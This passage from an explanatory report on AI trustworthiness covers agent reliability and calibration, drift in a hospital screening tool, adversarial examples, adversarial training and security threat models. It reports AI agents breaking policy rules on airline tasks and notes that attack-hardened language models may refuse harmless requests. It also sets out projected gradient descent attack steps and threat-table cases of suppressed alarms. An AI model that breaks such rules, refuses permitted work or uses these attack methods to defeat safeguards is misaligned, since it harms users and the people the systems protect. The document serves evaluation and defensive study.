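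The robustness scores were high for faults and changed formats, and varied more when the researchers reworded the instructions.

### Whether an agent can tell when it will fail

An unreliable agent is less of a problem if it can give a warning. After each task, the researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

An agent is well *calibrated* if it succeeds in 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence. If it states 90% on every task and succeeds in 55%, its calibration score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. *Discrimination*, measured by AUROC, is how well the stated confidence separates successes from failures. An agent that states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5, the same as chance, so users can't rely on its confidence to decide which answers to check.

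The Brier score combines the two. Agent A and Agent B both score 0.91 if they always state 90% confidence. Agent B cannot do better, because chance decides which of its attempts fail. Agent A could reach 1 by stating 100% on the tasks it always solves and 0% on the others. Consistency makes it possible to predict failures, although an agent may still predict them badly.

Calibration has improved in recent models, most clearly in Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved somewhat on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it fell from 0.77 to 0.57 between the two Gemini Flash models. The newer model's confidence matches its overall success rate more closely but is less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps it now solves the tasks that used to look difficult, and its remaining mistakes look like correct answers. If an organisation wants an agent to handle high-confidence cases and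 send the rest to a person, good discrimination is enough even with poor calibration, because staff can start with the least confident answers. Good calibration does not make up for poor discrimination, because staff still cannot tell which answers to check first.

Errors in a benchmark can also make an agent look overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a calibration score of 0.56 on all 50 airline tasks and 0.77 on the 26 clean ones. Some of its confident answers were probably right but were marked wrong because of errors in the answer key.

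### Why safety is not in the average

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score and treat any deterioration in it as a separate, hard constraint, because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have an excellent average.

GPT-5.5's results on the airline tasks show why this is wise. It broke a rule in 6.4% of cases, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. Multiplying the two and subtracting from 1 gives a safety score of 0.96. Including that score would have raised the model's overall score slightly, even though it broke a rule in 64 of every 1,000 requests. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models.

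Leaving safety out of the overall reliability score also means that the score doesn't reflect rule violations. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of the airline tasks, but this does not affect its overall reliability of 0.70. The separate safety score is an average, so an agent with a severe violation in 1% of tasks gets 0.99, the same as an agent with a minor violation in 4%. A company that wants a hard limit should set it on the number of severe violations.

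### How far the results carry

The researchers used only two benchmarks, which are a small sample of what people use agents for. They also tested each benchmark with only one *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results. A different scaffold could change the scores considerably. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that a language model's judgements about broken rules are not fully reliable.

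Each task was also run only a few times. The paper reports five runs per task, but the published airline scores seem to come from three. GPT-5.5's 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs (26 tasks run three times each), and no number of successes in 130 runs, or five per task, rounds to 79.5%. With so few runs, chance agreement inflates the consistency score. A task that an agent solves half the time should score 0, but on average it will score 0.33 after three runs and 0.2 after five. The small differences between agents therefore mean little.

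The researchers also claim that their metrics could have revealed the weaknesses behind several well-known incidents. For example, they say low outcome consistency would have been a warning sign in a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. This is not very convincing, because a chatbot that gave everyone the same illegal advice would have had perfect consistency, and it is easy to pick the right metric after an incident.

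Two imperfect agents with equal accuracy can fail in quite different ways. An agent that was right 100% of the time would also be reliable, since it would always give the same outcome and could always state full confidence. A common objection to studying reliability separately is therefore that sufficiently capable agents would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues reply that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that harder benchmarks replace the ones that models master.

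### The required success rate limits the length of the task

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortens the tasks it can handle by a factor of at least five.

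Most employers would want a success rate above 80%. If success falls with task length along the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, these two figures imply a 99% horizon of about four minutes at most. This is a rough extrapolation well beyond the measured range, and METR considers its current tasks unsuitable for measuring horizons beyond 16 hours. But it shows why it would be misleading to conclude that such a model can be left alone with two days of work.

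A time horizon also doesn't distinguish Agent A from Agent B. An 80% success rate on three-hour tasks could mean that the model solves the same 80% of tasks every time, or that it solves each task 80% of the time.

### Drift

All these tests ran under conditions that the researchers had fixed. In a hospital, conditions change. Drift is change over time in the data, or in the relation between inputs and right answers, after training. Three things can change, separately or together:

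- *The inputs.* The hospital's patients get older on average, or it takes over the children's clinic.
- *The base rate.* In a bad winter, 4% of patients have the condition instead of 2%. The tool's error rates stay the same, but its precision rises from 24.6% to 40%.
- *The meaning of the inputs.* Doctors start prescribing a drug that slows the heart, and a normal pulse is no longer reassuring. This is *concept drift*.

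The hospital can compare this week's laboratory values with those in the training data. This is quick because it doesn't require knowing which patients were ill. It would have caught the change in lactate units within a day. That change looks like drift, but it is a fault that requires repairing the software, not retraining the model. However, the comparison has limits, because inputs can change harmlessly and concept drift can do a lot of harm while the inputs look much the same. The number of alarms is another quick signal. If the tool usually raises 650 a month and suddenly raises 900, someone should find out why.

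The hospital can tell whether recall has fallen only by comparing the tool's output with the true diagnoses, which arrive late. It also needs diagnoses for the patients the tool did not flag, so it has to look for missed cases.

Even with good diagnoses, a fall in recall is hard to detect in a small group. Suppose recall falls from 80% to 70%. With 200 ill patients a month, the rule "investigate if the tool finds fewer than 150" would have about a 93% chance of catching this in the first month. Now suppose only ten of the ill patients are children, and the fall affects only them. A rule with about the same rate of false alarms, "investigate if the tool finds fewer than six of the ten", would catch it in only 15% of months. The hospital could pool several months of data on children, but it would then discover the problem later.

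Retraining is the obvious remedy, but the computing may be the smallest part of the work. The hospital needs enough new cases with correct diagnoses, some for training and others for testing, and at 200 ill patients a month, collecting them takes time. It also has to choose the alarm threshold again. Staff who have learned which patients the old model tended to miss have to learn this again for the new one, which may miss different patients even if it is equally accurate.

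Retraining can also teach the model something false. If an alarm leads to early treatment and the patient never develops the condition, the record will show a healthy patient with worrying readings. A model trained on many such records will learn to treat these readings as harmless. To avoid this, the hospital has to record which patients it treated because of an alarm and handle their records separately in training.

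A hospital that uses a language model from an outside provider may not control when the model changes. Rabanser and colleagues point out that providers update their models often, that an update can change reliability in ways that accuracy does not show, and that even a small edit to the instructions can alter an agent's behaviour. They recommend repeating the reliability tests automatically after each change and also at regular intervals. The regular tests matter because the world can change even if the model and its instructions do not.

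### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a supplier claims that its alarm service loses fewer than one alarm in 1,000 on the way to the doctor. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of *n* alarms in a row without a loss would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5% when *n* reaches ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 2,995. So about 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed is three divided by the claimed failure rate. If one alarm is lost during the test, the hospital needs about 4,700 trials in total.

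US aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft, so such claims have to rest largely on how engineers designed and checked the system. With far fewer trials, an agent that solved each of the 26 clean airline tasks once would only have shown a failure rate below about 11%.

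The trials also have to be independent, and repeating the same few tasks does not add independent trials. If testers happen to choose 30 tasks that Agent A can solve and run each 100 times, they will see 3,000 successes and no failures, even though Agent A fails at 10% of the tasks that customers bring. If the 30 tasks are chosen at random, there is about a 4% chance that Agent A can solve them all, so the testers have the evidence of only 30 trials. Similarly, if a network fault blocks every alarm for half a day, the hospital has seen one fault, not a dozen separate ones.

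The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same, but the rate can drift. At 650 alarms a month, the hospital needs more than four and a half months to collect 3,000. If the supplier then updates the software, those alarms are evidence about the old version. Adding new alarms to the old total can hide a problem. If the update raises the loss rate to 1%, the hospital will lose six or seven alarms in the next month, but the rate over the whole period will still be below 0.2%.

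Looking at the latest month separately would be better, but 650 alarms without a loss only support a loss rate below about one in 217. A hospital that wants to claim a lower rate has to use older data, and needs good reasons to think that nothing relevant has changed since.

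## Robustness: performance under changed conditions, and its cost in accuracy

A reliability figure holds only for the conditions in the specification. Robustness concerns how well the system performs under other conditions. NIST again uses the definition in ISO/IEC TS 5723, which says a robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances".

The boundary between reliability and robustness depends on the hospital's specification. The screening tool that fails on two-year-olds is unreliable if the specification covers children, but merely not robust to them if it covers only adults. A supplier can therefore turn a reliability problem into a robustness problem by narrowing the specification, without changing the tool.

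Under this definition, a system can also be perfectly robust and still perform poorly. A policy of flagging nobody is right about 98% of patients however their laboratory values change, so its accuracy is perfectly robust. The robustness scores for AI agents in the previous section have the same flaw, since an agent that solves 20% of its tasks both before and after a change gets the maximum score. It is better to measure how well a system performs under changed conditions than how much its performance drops.

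NIST also demands that a system limit the harm it might do to people when it is used in an unexpected setting. A tool that detects a two-year-old's record and gives no score meets this demand, even though it hasn't maintained its performance.

### Robust against what?

A supplier's claim that a model is robust is meaningful only if it names a set of changes, because every model is robust to some changes and none is robust to all. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of changes that no classifier can withstand. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, anyone who may alter each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can sort identical pictures. If no changes are allowed, robustness is just accuracy. A hospital can test a specific claim, such as "It finds at least 75%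 of ill patients when any one laboratory value is missing."

Which changes a model should withstand depends on the application, as Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. For photographs, researchers have studied rotations, shifts and smooth distortions as well as small changes to each pixel. For the hospital's tool, the obvious candidates are noisy measurements, missing fields and patients from a new hospital. Success on one of these changes is weak evidence of success on the others, and a model may also fail when the same change is larger. Mądry and colleagues trained a model to read handwritten digits when an attacker could alter each pixel by up to 0.3. In their tests, it read at least 89% of the digits correctly at that limit, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it.

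Results can also differ greatly for the same set of changes, depending on how a change is picked from it. Suppose the tool uses 20 readings per patient and finds 160 of the 200 ill patients. For 70 of those 160, the alarm would not go off without one particular reading. If each patient's record loses one reading at random, the hospital misses three or four more patients, and recall falls from 80% to about 78%. If somebody deletes the most damaging reading from each record, all 70 alarms disappear and recall falls to 45%.

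The random figure is relevant for natural changes that nobody aims at the model, such as a broken sensor, a busy nurse or a different hospital. Testers can measure the effect of these changes by collecting enough examples, as researchers did when they tested the updated Epic sepsis model at four health systems. The worst-case figure is relevant when somebody wants the model to fail. It is also useful for natural changes when the hospital doesn't know how often each will occur, because it holds for any mixture of them.

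Worst-case changes do so much more damage partly because random ones cancel out. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If a model adds these up with equal weights, and noise moves each value up or down by one unit at random, the total typically shifts by about √3,072, or 55 units. An attacker who moves every value by one unit in the harmful direction shifts the total by 3,072 units.

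### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The model classified 93.81% of new photographs correctly, but 0.00% when an attack could change each colour value by up to about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

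The first figure is *clean accuracy*, measured on unaltered test inputs, and the second is *robust accuracy*, measured on the same inputs after a defined attack.

Attackers find such examples with the same mathematics that developers use for training. Training adjusts the model to reduce the *loss*, a number that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The attack leaves the model alone and adjusts the picture to increase the loss. In the version that Mądry and colleagues used, projected gradient descent, the attacker does the following:

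1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of the original picture.
2. Work out for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value a small step in that direction.
4. Pull back any value that has gone beyond the limit, and repeat from step 2.

### Adversarial training

The usual defence is to put such examples into the training. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as one formula:

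min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

- *x* is a picture and *y* its correct label.
- *δ* is a change to the picture, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make.
- *L(θ, x + δ, y)* is the loss on the changed picture for a model with parameters *θ*.
- *Max over δ in S* means the attacker chooses the change with the highest loss.
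- *The average over (x, y)* runs over all the pictures the model might receive.
- *Min over θ* means the developer chooses the parameters for which this average is lowest.

This formula differs from ordinary training only in the "max", which the developer uses to prepare for the worst change to each picture. The formula still averages over the pictures, so a model can score well on it and perform very badly on a rare kind of picture.

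Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it by attacking each picture for a few steps. Mądry and colleagues checked this approximation by running the attack on a handful of pictures, using 100,000 random starting points for each, and found that the resulting losses were close together. This suggests much worse changes are hard to find by this method, but it doesn't prove there are none.

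Adversarial training takes much more computing than ordinary training. With seven attack steps per picture, the developer has to run the network forwards and backwards about eight times for each update instead of once. It also needs a larger network. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks that could learn the task by ordinary training put every picture into the same class when trained adversarially.

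Their large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training, its results depended on the attack:

| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step | 56.1% |
| 7 steps | 50.0% |
| 20 steps | 45.8% |

The network is the same in all four rows, so a measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, which a better attack may lower. Many defences that looked good in their first tests later turned out not to work. Researchers now mostly report results against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, which at least makes the figures comparable.

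The network withstood nearly half of the attacks, but the table also shows that its clean accuracy was 7.9 points lower than with ordinary training. Researchers have argued since about 2018 over whether this loss is unavoidable.

### A task where robustness must cost accuracy

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, a 2018 comparison of 18 image models, found that the more accurate models were generally less robust. A pattern among 18 models doesn't prove that this trade-off is unavoidable, but Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task for which they proved that it is.

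In their task, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong clue equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also many weak clues, say 10,000. Each is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 if the label is +1, or −0.03 if it is −1. The sign of a single weak clue matches the label only about 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 removes nearly all the noise, and the sign of the average matches the label more than 99% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on the weak clues.

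Suppose an attacker can move every clue by 0.06. This is far too little to turn the strong clue from +1 into −1. But it moves the average of the weak clues from 0.03 to −0.03, so together they point to the wrong label more than 99% of the time.

A classifier can't identify an attack from a contradiction between the strong clue and the weak ones, because the same contradiction occurs naturally. Suppose the strong clue is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and wrong in the other 50. If an attacker reverses the weak clues in one of the 950, the result looks exactly like an untouched case from the 50 that has the other label, so a classifier that gets the attacked case right must get the untouched one wrong.

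If the classifier is 99% accurate on untouched cases, it makes ten errors in 1,000. If all ten are in the group of 50, it gets 20% of that group wrong, and so it can get at most 20% of the attacked 950 right. That is 190 out of 1,000, a robust accuracy of 19%. The maximum would be lower if the ten errors were among the 950 instead.

In general, if the strong clue is right with probability *p* and the error rate on clean data is at most *δ*, the robust accuracy is at most *δp*/(1 − *p*).

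| Clean accuracy with *p* = 0.95 | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the strong clue achieves the figures in the last row. The theorem holds for any classifier, however complex it is and however much training data it has. For this task, reaching 95% robust accuracy requires giving up four percentage points of clean accuracy.

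Tsipras and colleagues also found an exception in real data. With few training examples, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, most clearly for handwritten digits, probably because it reduced the model's reliance on accidental details. With more examples, it lowered clean accuracy instead.

### Whether real classes are far enough apart

The proof assumes that cases from the two classes are so close that a small change can make one look like the other. Yang and colleagues tested this assumption on four collections of real images. They measured the distance between each image and the nearest one from a different class, defining distance as the largest difference in any one colour value.

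In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attack may change an image by at most 0.031. After Yang and colleagues removed a few duplicates and very noisy images, the smallest distance between classes in each of the four datasets was at least three times the usual attack's limit.

If the classes are at least 2*r* apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and withstand every change of less than *r*. It only has to choose the class that contains the example closest to the picture. In CIFAR-10, a cat picture that an attacker has changed by 0.031 is still at most 0.031 from the nearest cat picture and at least 0.181 from any picture of another class. Tsipras's artificial task does not meet this condition, because the random weak clues overlap between classes and the strong clue is sometimes wrong. Yang and colleagues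 conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent in image classification.

This seems right for the pictures in these collections, but a perfect classifier would also have to recognize cats in pictures nobody has taken yet. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only finite collections and that real tasks are messier than benchmarks. In a hospital, for example, two patients with nearly identical readings may well have different diagnoses, so no classifier could separate them even without an attacker.

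In their own experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood the attack on about 93% of the training pictures but on only 44% of new ones, which supports their diagnosis that the networks fail to generalise. Dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap between training and test results for every method they tried it with. But on CIFAR-10, it improved robust accuracy in only two of four cases and lowered it slightly in the others. Clean accuracy never rose above 86.5%, compared with about 94% for ordinary training.

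### From existence to learning

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple algorithm always finds a perfectly accurate one. It argues that these two facts together don't ensure that anyone can learn a robust classifier.

Suppose one input reveals the label, but an attacker can overwrite that input. The label also follows from 30 other yes/no inputs, which the attacker can't change, by a rule with no pattern. A complete list of the rule's answers would be a perfectly accurate and robust classifier. But there are more than a billion combinations, and a learner with 50,000 examples has no information about nearly all of them. Real pictures have far more structure than this, so the example shows only that learning a robust classifier can fail.

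Human vision is the usual evidence that robust vision is possible, since tiny changes to a photograph don't fool people. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, and that machines may do better because they use brittle details that people ignore. If so, a robust model might be only as accurate as people, which would be acceptable for many uses.

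The latest theoretical result is more favourable to robustness. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the best possible classifier for untouched inputs with the best possible classifier against an attacker who may move each input by a distance *ε*. It shows that, for two-class problems, their decision boundaries are close together. The distance between the boundaries grows at most in proportion to √*ε* if the original boundary has corners, and at most in proportion to *ε* if it is smooth. Reducing *ε* by a factor of a hundred therefore lowers the bound by a factor of ten in the first case and a hundred in the second.

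This measures how far the boundary moves, not how many cases end up on the wrong side. A small move through many cases may reduce accuracy more than a large move through few.

The theorem requires very flexible classifiers. Morris and colleagues contrast this with earlier work, describing Tsipras's result as one about linear classifiers, although Tsipras's theorem covers all classifiers. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues assume inputs that vary smoothly, while Tsipras's strong clue takes only two values. Morris and colleagues' theorem also requires a lot of data. With *d* inputs per case, the guarantee needs up to about 1/*ε*^(3*d*) training cases, which is 10³⁰ for ten inputs and an *ε* of 0.1. Fewer may well be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

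The theorems show that robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict on some tasks, but there is no proof that classifying ordinary photographs is one of them. There is evidence that better training can recover some of the accuracy that current methods lose. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, weakened the attacks during training, but only on pictures that were already close to the model's decision boundary. The finished model was about as robust as before, and with a suitable setting its accuracy on unaltered pictures improved, so that part of the loss was apparently unnecessary.

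The loss of accuracy from standard adversarial training has not shrunk much, though. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) call the trade-off "persistent". When they applied the standard method to a much newer type of network, the network reached 85.04% clean and 43.60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, both slightly below the figures of Mądry and colleagues in 2017.

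### What robustness has cost in practice

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy but not how accurate an ordinary model would be. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this baseline for 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. It compares each model with the most accurate ordinary model on the same data and, where possible, with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture.

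The models fall into four tracks. In three, the attacker may change every colour value by a small amount. In the other, the total change is limited, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A total of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, moves each value by only about 2.3 of 255 steps, so this attack is weaker.

| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
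|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 points | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The gap to the best ordinary model is the accuracy a buyer gives up by choosing an average robust model instead. It overstates the accuracy lost to robustness itself, because the best ordinary models often have better architectures. The gap between robust models and their matched ordinary models is the fairer estimate. Only two robust models were more accurate than their match, by 0.4 points each.

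The accuracy lost in making a model robust varies a lot with the task. The loss is about twice as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, which has images of the same size but only ten classes instead of 100. Anyone who wants to know the loss on a different task will have to measure it.

The accuracy lost to robustness has also fallen. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the average robust model trailed the best ordinary one in accuracy by 25 points in 2019 and by 14 points in 2024. This fits the view that training methods cause much of the loss, though the gap may still level off well above zero.

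VanillaBench is the work of a single author, and 94 of its 184 architecture matches are approximate because nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture. At least one of these approximate matches looks wrong. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, and Bunzel puts it 20.21 points below its match, which would make the match 95.34% accurate. He uses the same figure for that architecture on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. The 14.0-point figure from exact matches is therefore more believable than the 17.5-point figure, although it rests on only ten models.

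Some captions also contradict the tables. One gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, while the average in the table is 87.5%. The tables are more consistent with each other, so they are the safer source. The newest robust models date from 2024, so the benchmark can't show whether the gap has narrowed since.

### When the robust model is the better choice

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) produced it by adding a filter to an adversarially trained model. When an internal signal is close to its average over the training pictures, the filter replaces it with that average. Such small variations carry little information about the picture, but an attacker can exploit them. The filter raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% and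 left clean accuracy almost unchanged. It may also hinder attacks that follow the slope of the loss, because the slope is zero inside the filtered range. A different kind of attack might therefore be more effective.

The best ordinary model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%. On untouched pictures, the robust model therefore makes nearly 13 times as many mistakes (6.4% instead of 0.5%). Suppose the ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong, as Yang's did, and that a share *f* of all pictures is under attack. The two models are then right equally often when

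99.5 × (1 − *f*) = 93.6 × (1 − *f*) + 75.28 × *f*

The solution is *f* = 5.9 / (5.9 + 75.28), or about 7.3%.

| Share of pictures under attack | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5% | 93.6% |
| 1% | 98.5% | 93.4% |
| 7.3% | 92.2% | 92.3% |
| 20% | 79.6% | 89.9% |

An attack rate of 7.3% is very high for most systems. As an example, Yang and colleagues note that nearly all the street signs a self-driving car passes are ordinary. They warn that designers may give up on robustness altogether if it reduces accuracy.

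But the break-even figure depends on the ordinary model's clean accuracy and on how often attacks against it succeed. If that model has 96% clean accuracy, the median of Bunzel's matched CIFAR-10 models, the break-even falls to 3.1%. If attacks on the ordinary model fail half the time, it rises to about 19%.

The harm done by each mistake matters even more. The calculation counts all mistakes equally, but attackers try to cause the ones that benefit them. If a mistake under attack does 50 times as much harm as an accidental one, the robust model is better once about one picture in 640 is attacked. Developers of a photo album and a border control system could therefore reasonably choose different models based on the same figures.

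The share of attacked pictures can also change. If people discover that attacks on the ordinary model always work, they will probably attack it more often, so a low rate in the past is poor evidence that the rate will stay low. The 75.28% also applies only to changes of up to 8 steps per colour value, and an attacker who can stick a label on the object or hold up a different picture isn't bound by that limit.

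The same method works for natural changes, and is more reliable there. If a more robust model loses *c* points on unchanged inputs and gains *g* points on changed ones, it is better once the share of changed inputs exceeds *c*/(*c* + *g*). Suppose a new version of the hospital's tool handles missing laboratory values. It finds 79% of ill patients with complete records, compared with 80% for the old version, and 70% of those with incomplete records, compared with 50%. The new version finds more patients if more than 1/21 of the ill patients, or about 5%, have incomplete records. The hospital can count these patients, and somebody noticing that the old version handles them badly won't make them more common.

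### Language models

These figures should not be applied to language models. An attacker can slightly change every pixel in a picture of a cat and still leave it looking like a cat, but text cannot be changed in such small steps. Deleting the word "no" from a medical note reverses its meaning, while a complete paraphrase may preserve it. The natural set of changes to test is therefore every way of asking the same question, which nobody can list.

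A model with high average accuracy can still perform poorly in the worst case. Suppose there are 20 ways to word each question, and a model has an independent 98% chance of answering each version correctly. Its average accuracy is 98%, but it answers all 20 versions correctly for only 67% of the questions (0.98²⁰). Agent B in the previous section had the same problem with repeated runs instead of changes in wording.

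To find out whether robustness reduces accuracy, researchers would have to train two copies of the same language model, only one of them to withstand the most damaging wordings they can find, and compare the two on ordinary questions. The comparison should count unnecessary refusals as errors, as well as wrong answers, because a model trained to resist tricky requests may also refuse harmless ones that resemble them.

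## Security: protecting the system against attackers

The attacker in a robustness test is mostly a way to find the worst input. Security deals with real people who want something from the system and may try to get it by altering its inputs or by other means.

NIST calls a system secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. Leslie describes the same three properties. *Integrity* means that nobody has altered or damaged the system without permission. *Availability* means that authorised users can use it when they need it. *Confidentiality* means that private information stays hidden from people who have no right to see it. A system can satisfy some of these properties and fail another. For example, a hospital that permanently switched off its screening tool would protect integrity and confidentiality quite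 well, but authorised staff could no longer use the tool.

Attackers can violate each property in any part of the system, not just in the model.

| Part | Integrity | Availability | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Somebody relabels ill patients as healthy | Somebody deletes the records needed for retraining | Earlier patients' records leak |
| Model weights (the numbers fixed in training) | An intruder swaps the file for an altered one | Criminals encrypt the only copy | A competitor copies the file |
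| Inputs | An intruder changes a lactate value | An attacker blocks the laboratory feed | An outsider reads the values on their way to the tool |
| Outputs | Somebody suppresses an alarm | A flood of false requests delays the alarms | A curious employee sees who triggered an alarm |
| Tools the software can use | The software writes a false entry into a record | An attacker locks the software out of the paging service | The software sends a record to an outside address |
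| Suppliers | An update contains a hidden change | An attack on the supplier stops the service | A supplier's stolen password opens patient files |

The hospital would notice a blocked laboratory feed within hours, but it might never notice that someone had copied the model file. The original model works exactly as before, so measuring its accuracy, reliability or robustness cannot reveal the theft.

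### A threat model for the hospital

No system is secure against every attacker, so a claim of security needs a *threat model*, a statement of what the defenders assume an attacker wants, knows and can change. The hospital might start by considering four attackers.

| Attacker | Wants | Knows | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang | A ransom | That the hospital depends on the tool | Whatever a stolen staff password opens |
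| Rival developer | A copy of the model | Which readings the tool uses | Its own queries, sent through a customer account |
| Dishonest employee | Fewer alarms on an overworked ward | Which readings raise the score | Readings in the ward's own records |
| Intruder at the supplier | Access to many hospitals at once | The full design of the software | The next update |

A threat model should also list the threats it excludes. Here, the hospital assumes that nobody tampers with the blood samples and that the database administrators are honest. Either assumption may be wrong, and writing them down lets others challenge them.

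The table also helps in choosing a remedy. In the robustness section, deleting the most damaging reading from each record cut the tool's recall from 80% to 45%. The dishonest employee could make the same deletions. The supplier could train a model that depends less on single readings, or the hospital could require a second person to approve every deletion. Requiring approval would leave the model just as fragile, but far fewer people could exploit the weakness.

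### Why a good record says little about the next attack

The record of 3,000 alarms without a loss, described in the reliability section, is good evidence only while conditions stay the same, and an attacker tries to change them. Someone who finds an input that suppresses an alarm can use it every time, so the failure rate for the patients they target jumps from nearly zero to 100%.

Attackers can improve their odds by trying repeatedly. An attack with a one in 1,000 chance of success has a 95% chance of working at least once in 3,000 independent attempts. A system may go a year without incidents only because nobody tried to attack it.

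Attackers also study the defence. Researchers have broken published defences for language models, as they did for image classifiers, by designing new attacks tailored to each defence. A security test is therefore informative only if the testers know how the defence works and have time to look for a way around it. Even then, a better attack can make the result out of date.

Natural changes don't adapt to defenses as attackers do. A laboratory that switches its units won't look for another way to confuse the tool once the software checks them. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *natural robustness*, which concerns changes that arise on their own, from *adversarial robustness*, which concerns deliberate manipulation. Robustness and security overlap in adversarial robustness. The overlap excludes a tool that fails on two-year-olds, because nobody is attacking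 it, and a stolen model, because theft doesn't make the model fail.

### Why the AI Act treats adversarial examples as cybersecurity

Machine-learning researchers usually classify adversarial examples under robustness. This makes sense for measurement, because robust accuracy does not depend on the motive of whoever altered the input. Leslie also puts them under robustness, and even includes data poisoning there.

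Article 15 of the AI Act sorts problems by their cause. In the European Commission's published text, paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 covers "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, including through adversarial examples. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect the legal terms with machine-learning research, partly to help the people writing the technical standards.

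Whether a failure is classified as an accidental fault or an attack could matter in a dispute. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", while paragraph 5 requires security measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". On a plain reading, the first duty is stricter, which gives a supplier some reason to blame a failure on an attacker. When a lactate value is wrong, the hospital may never learn whether someone changed it deliberately, so it should insist on tests for both accidental faults and attacks.

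A dishonest employee with permission to edit records is hard to classify, because they may not count as an "unauthorised third party", yet a deliberate false entry is not an ordinary error either. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets robustness in this context as covering deliberate attempts by users as well as third parties to get around a system's safeguards, which would include the employee. It also argues that Article 15 concerns how systems behave under interference, not theft or copying of the model. This describes the article's emphasis fairly, although paragraph 5 does mention confidentiality attacks.

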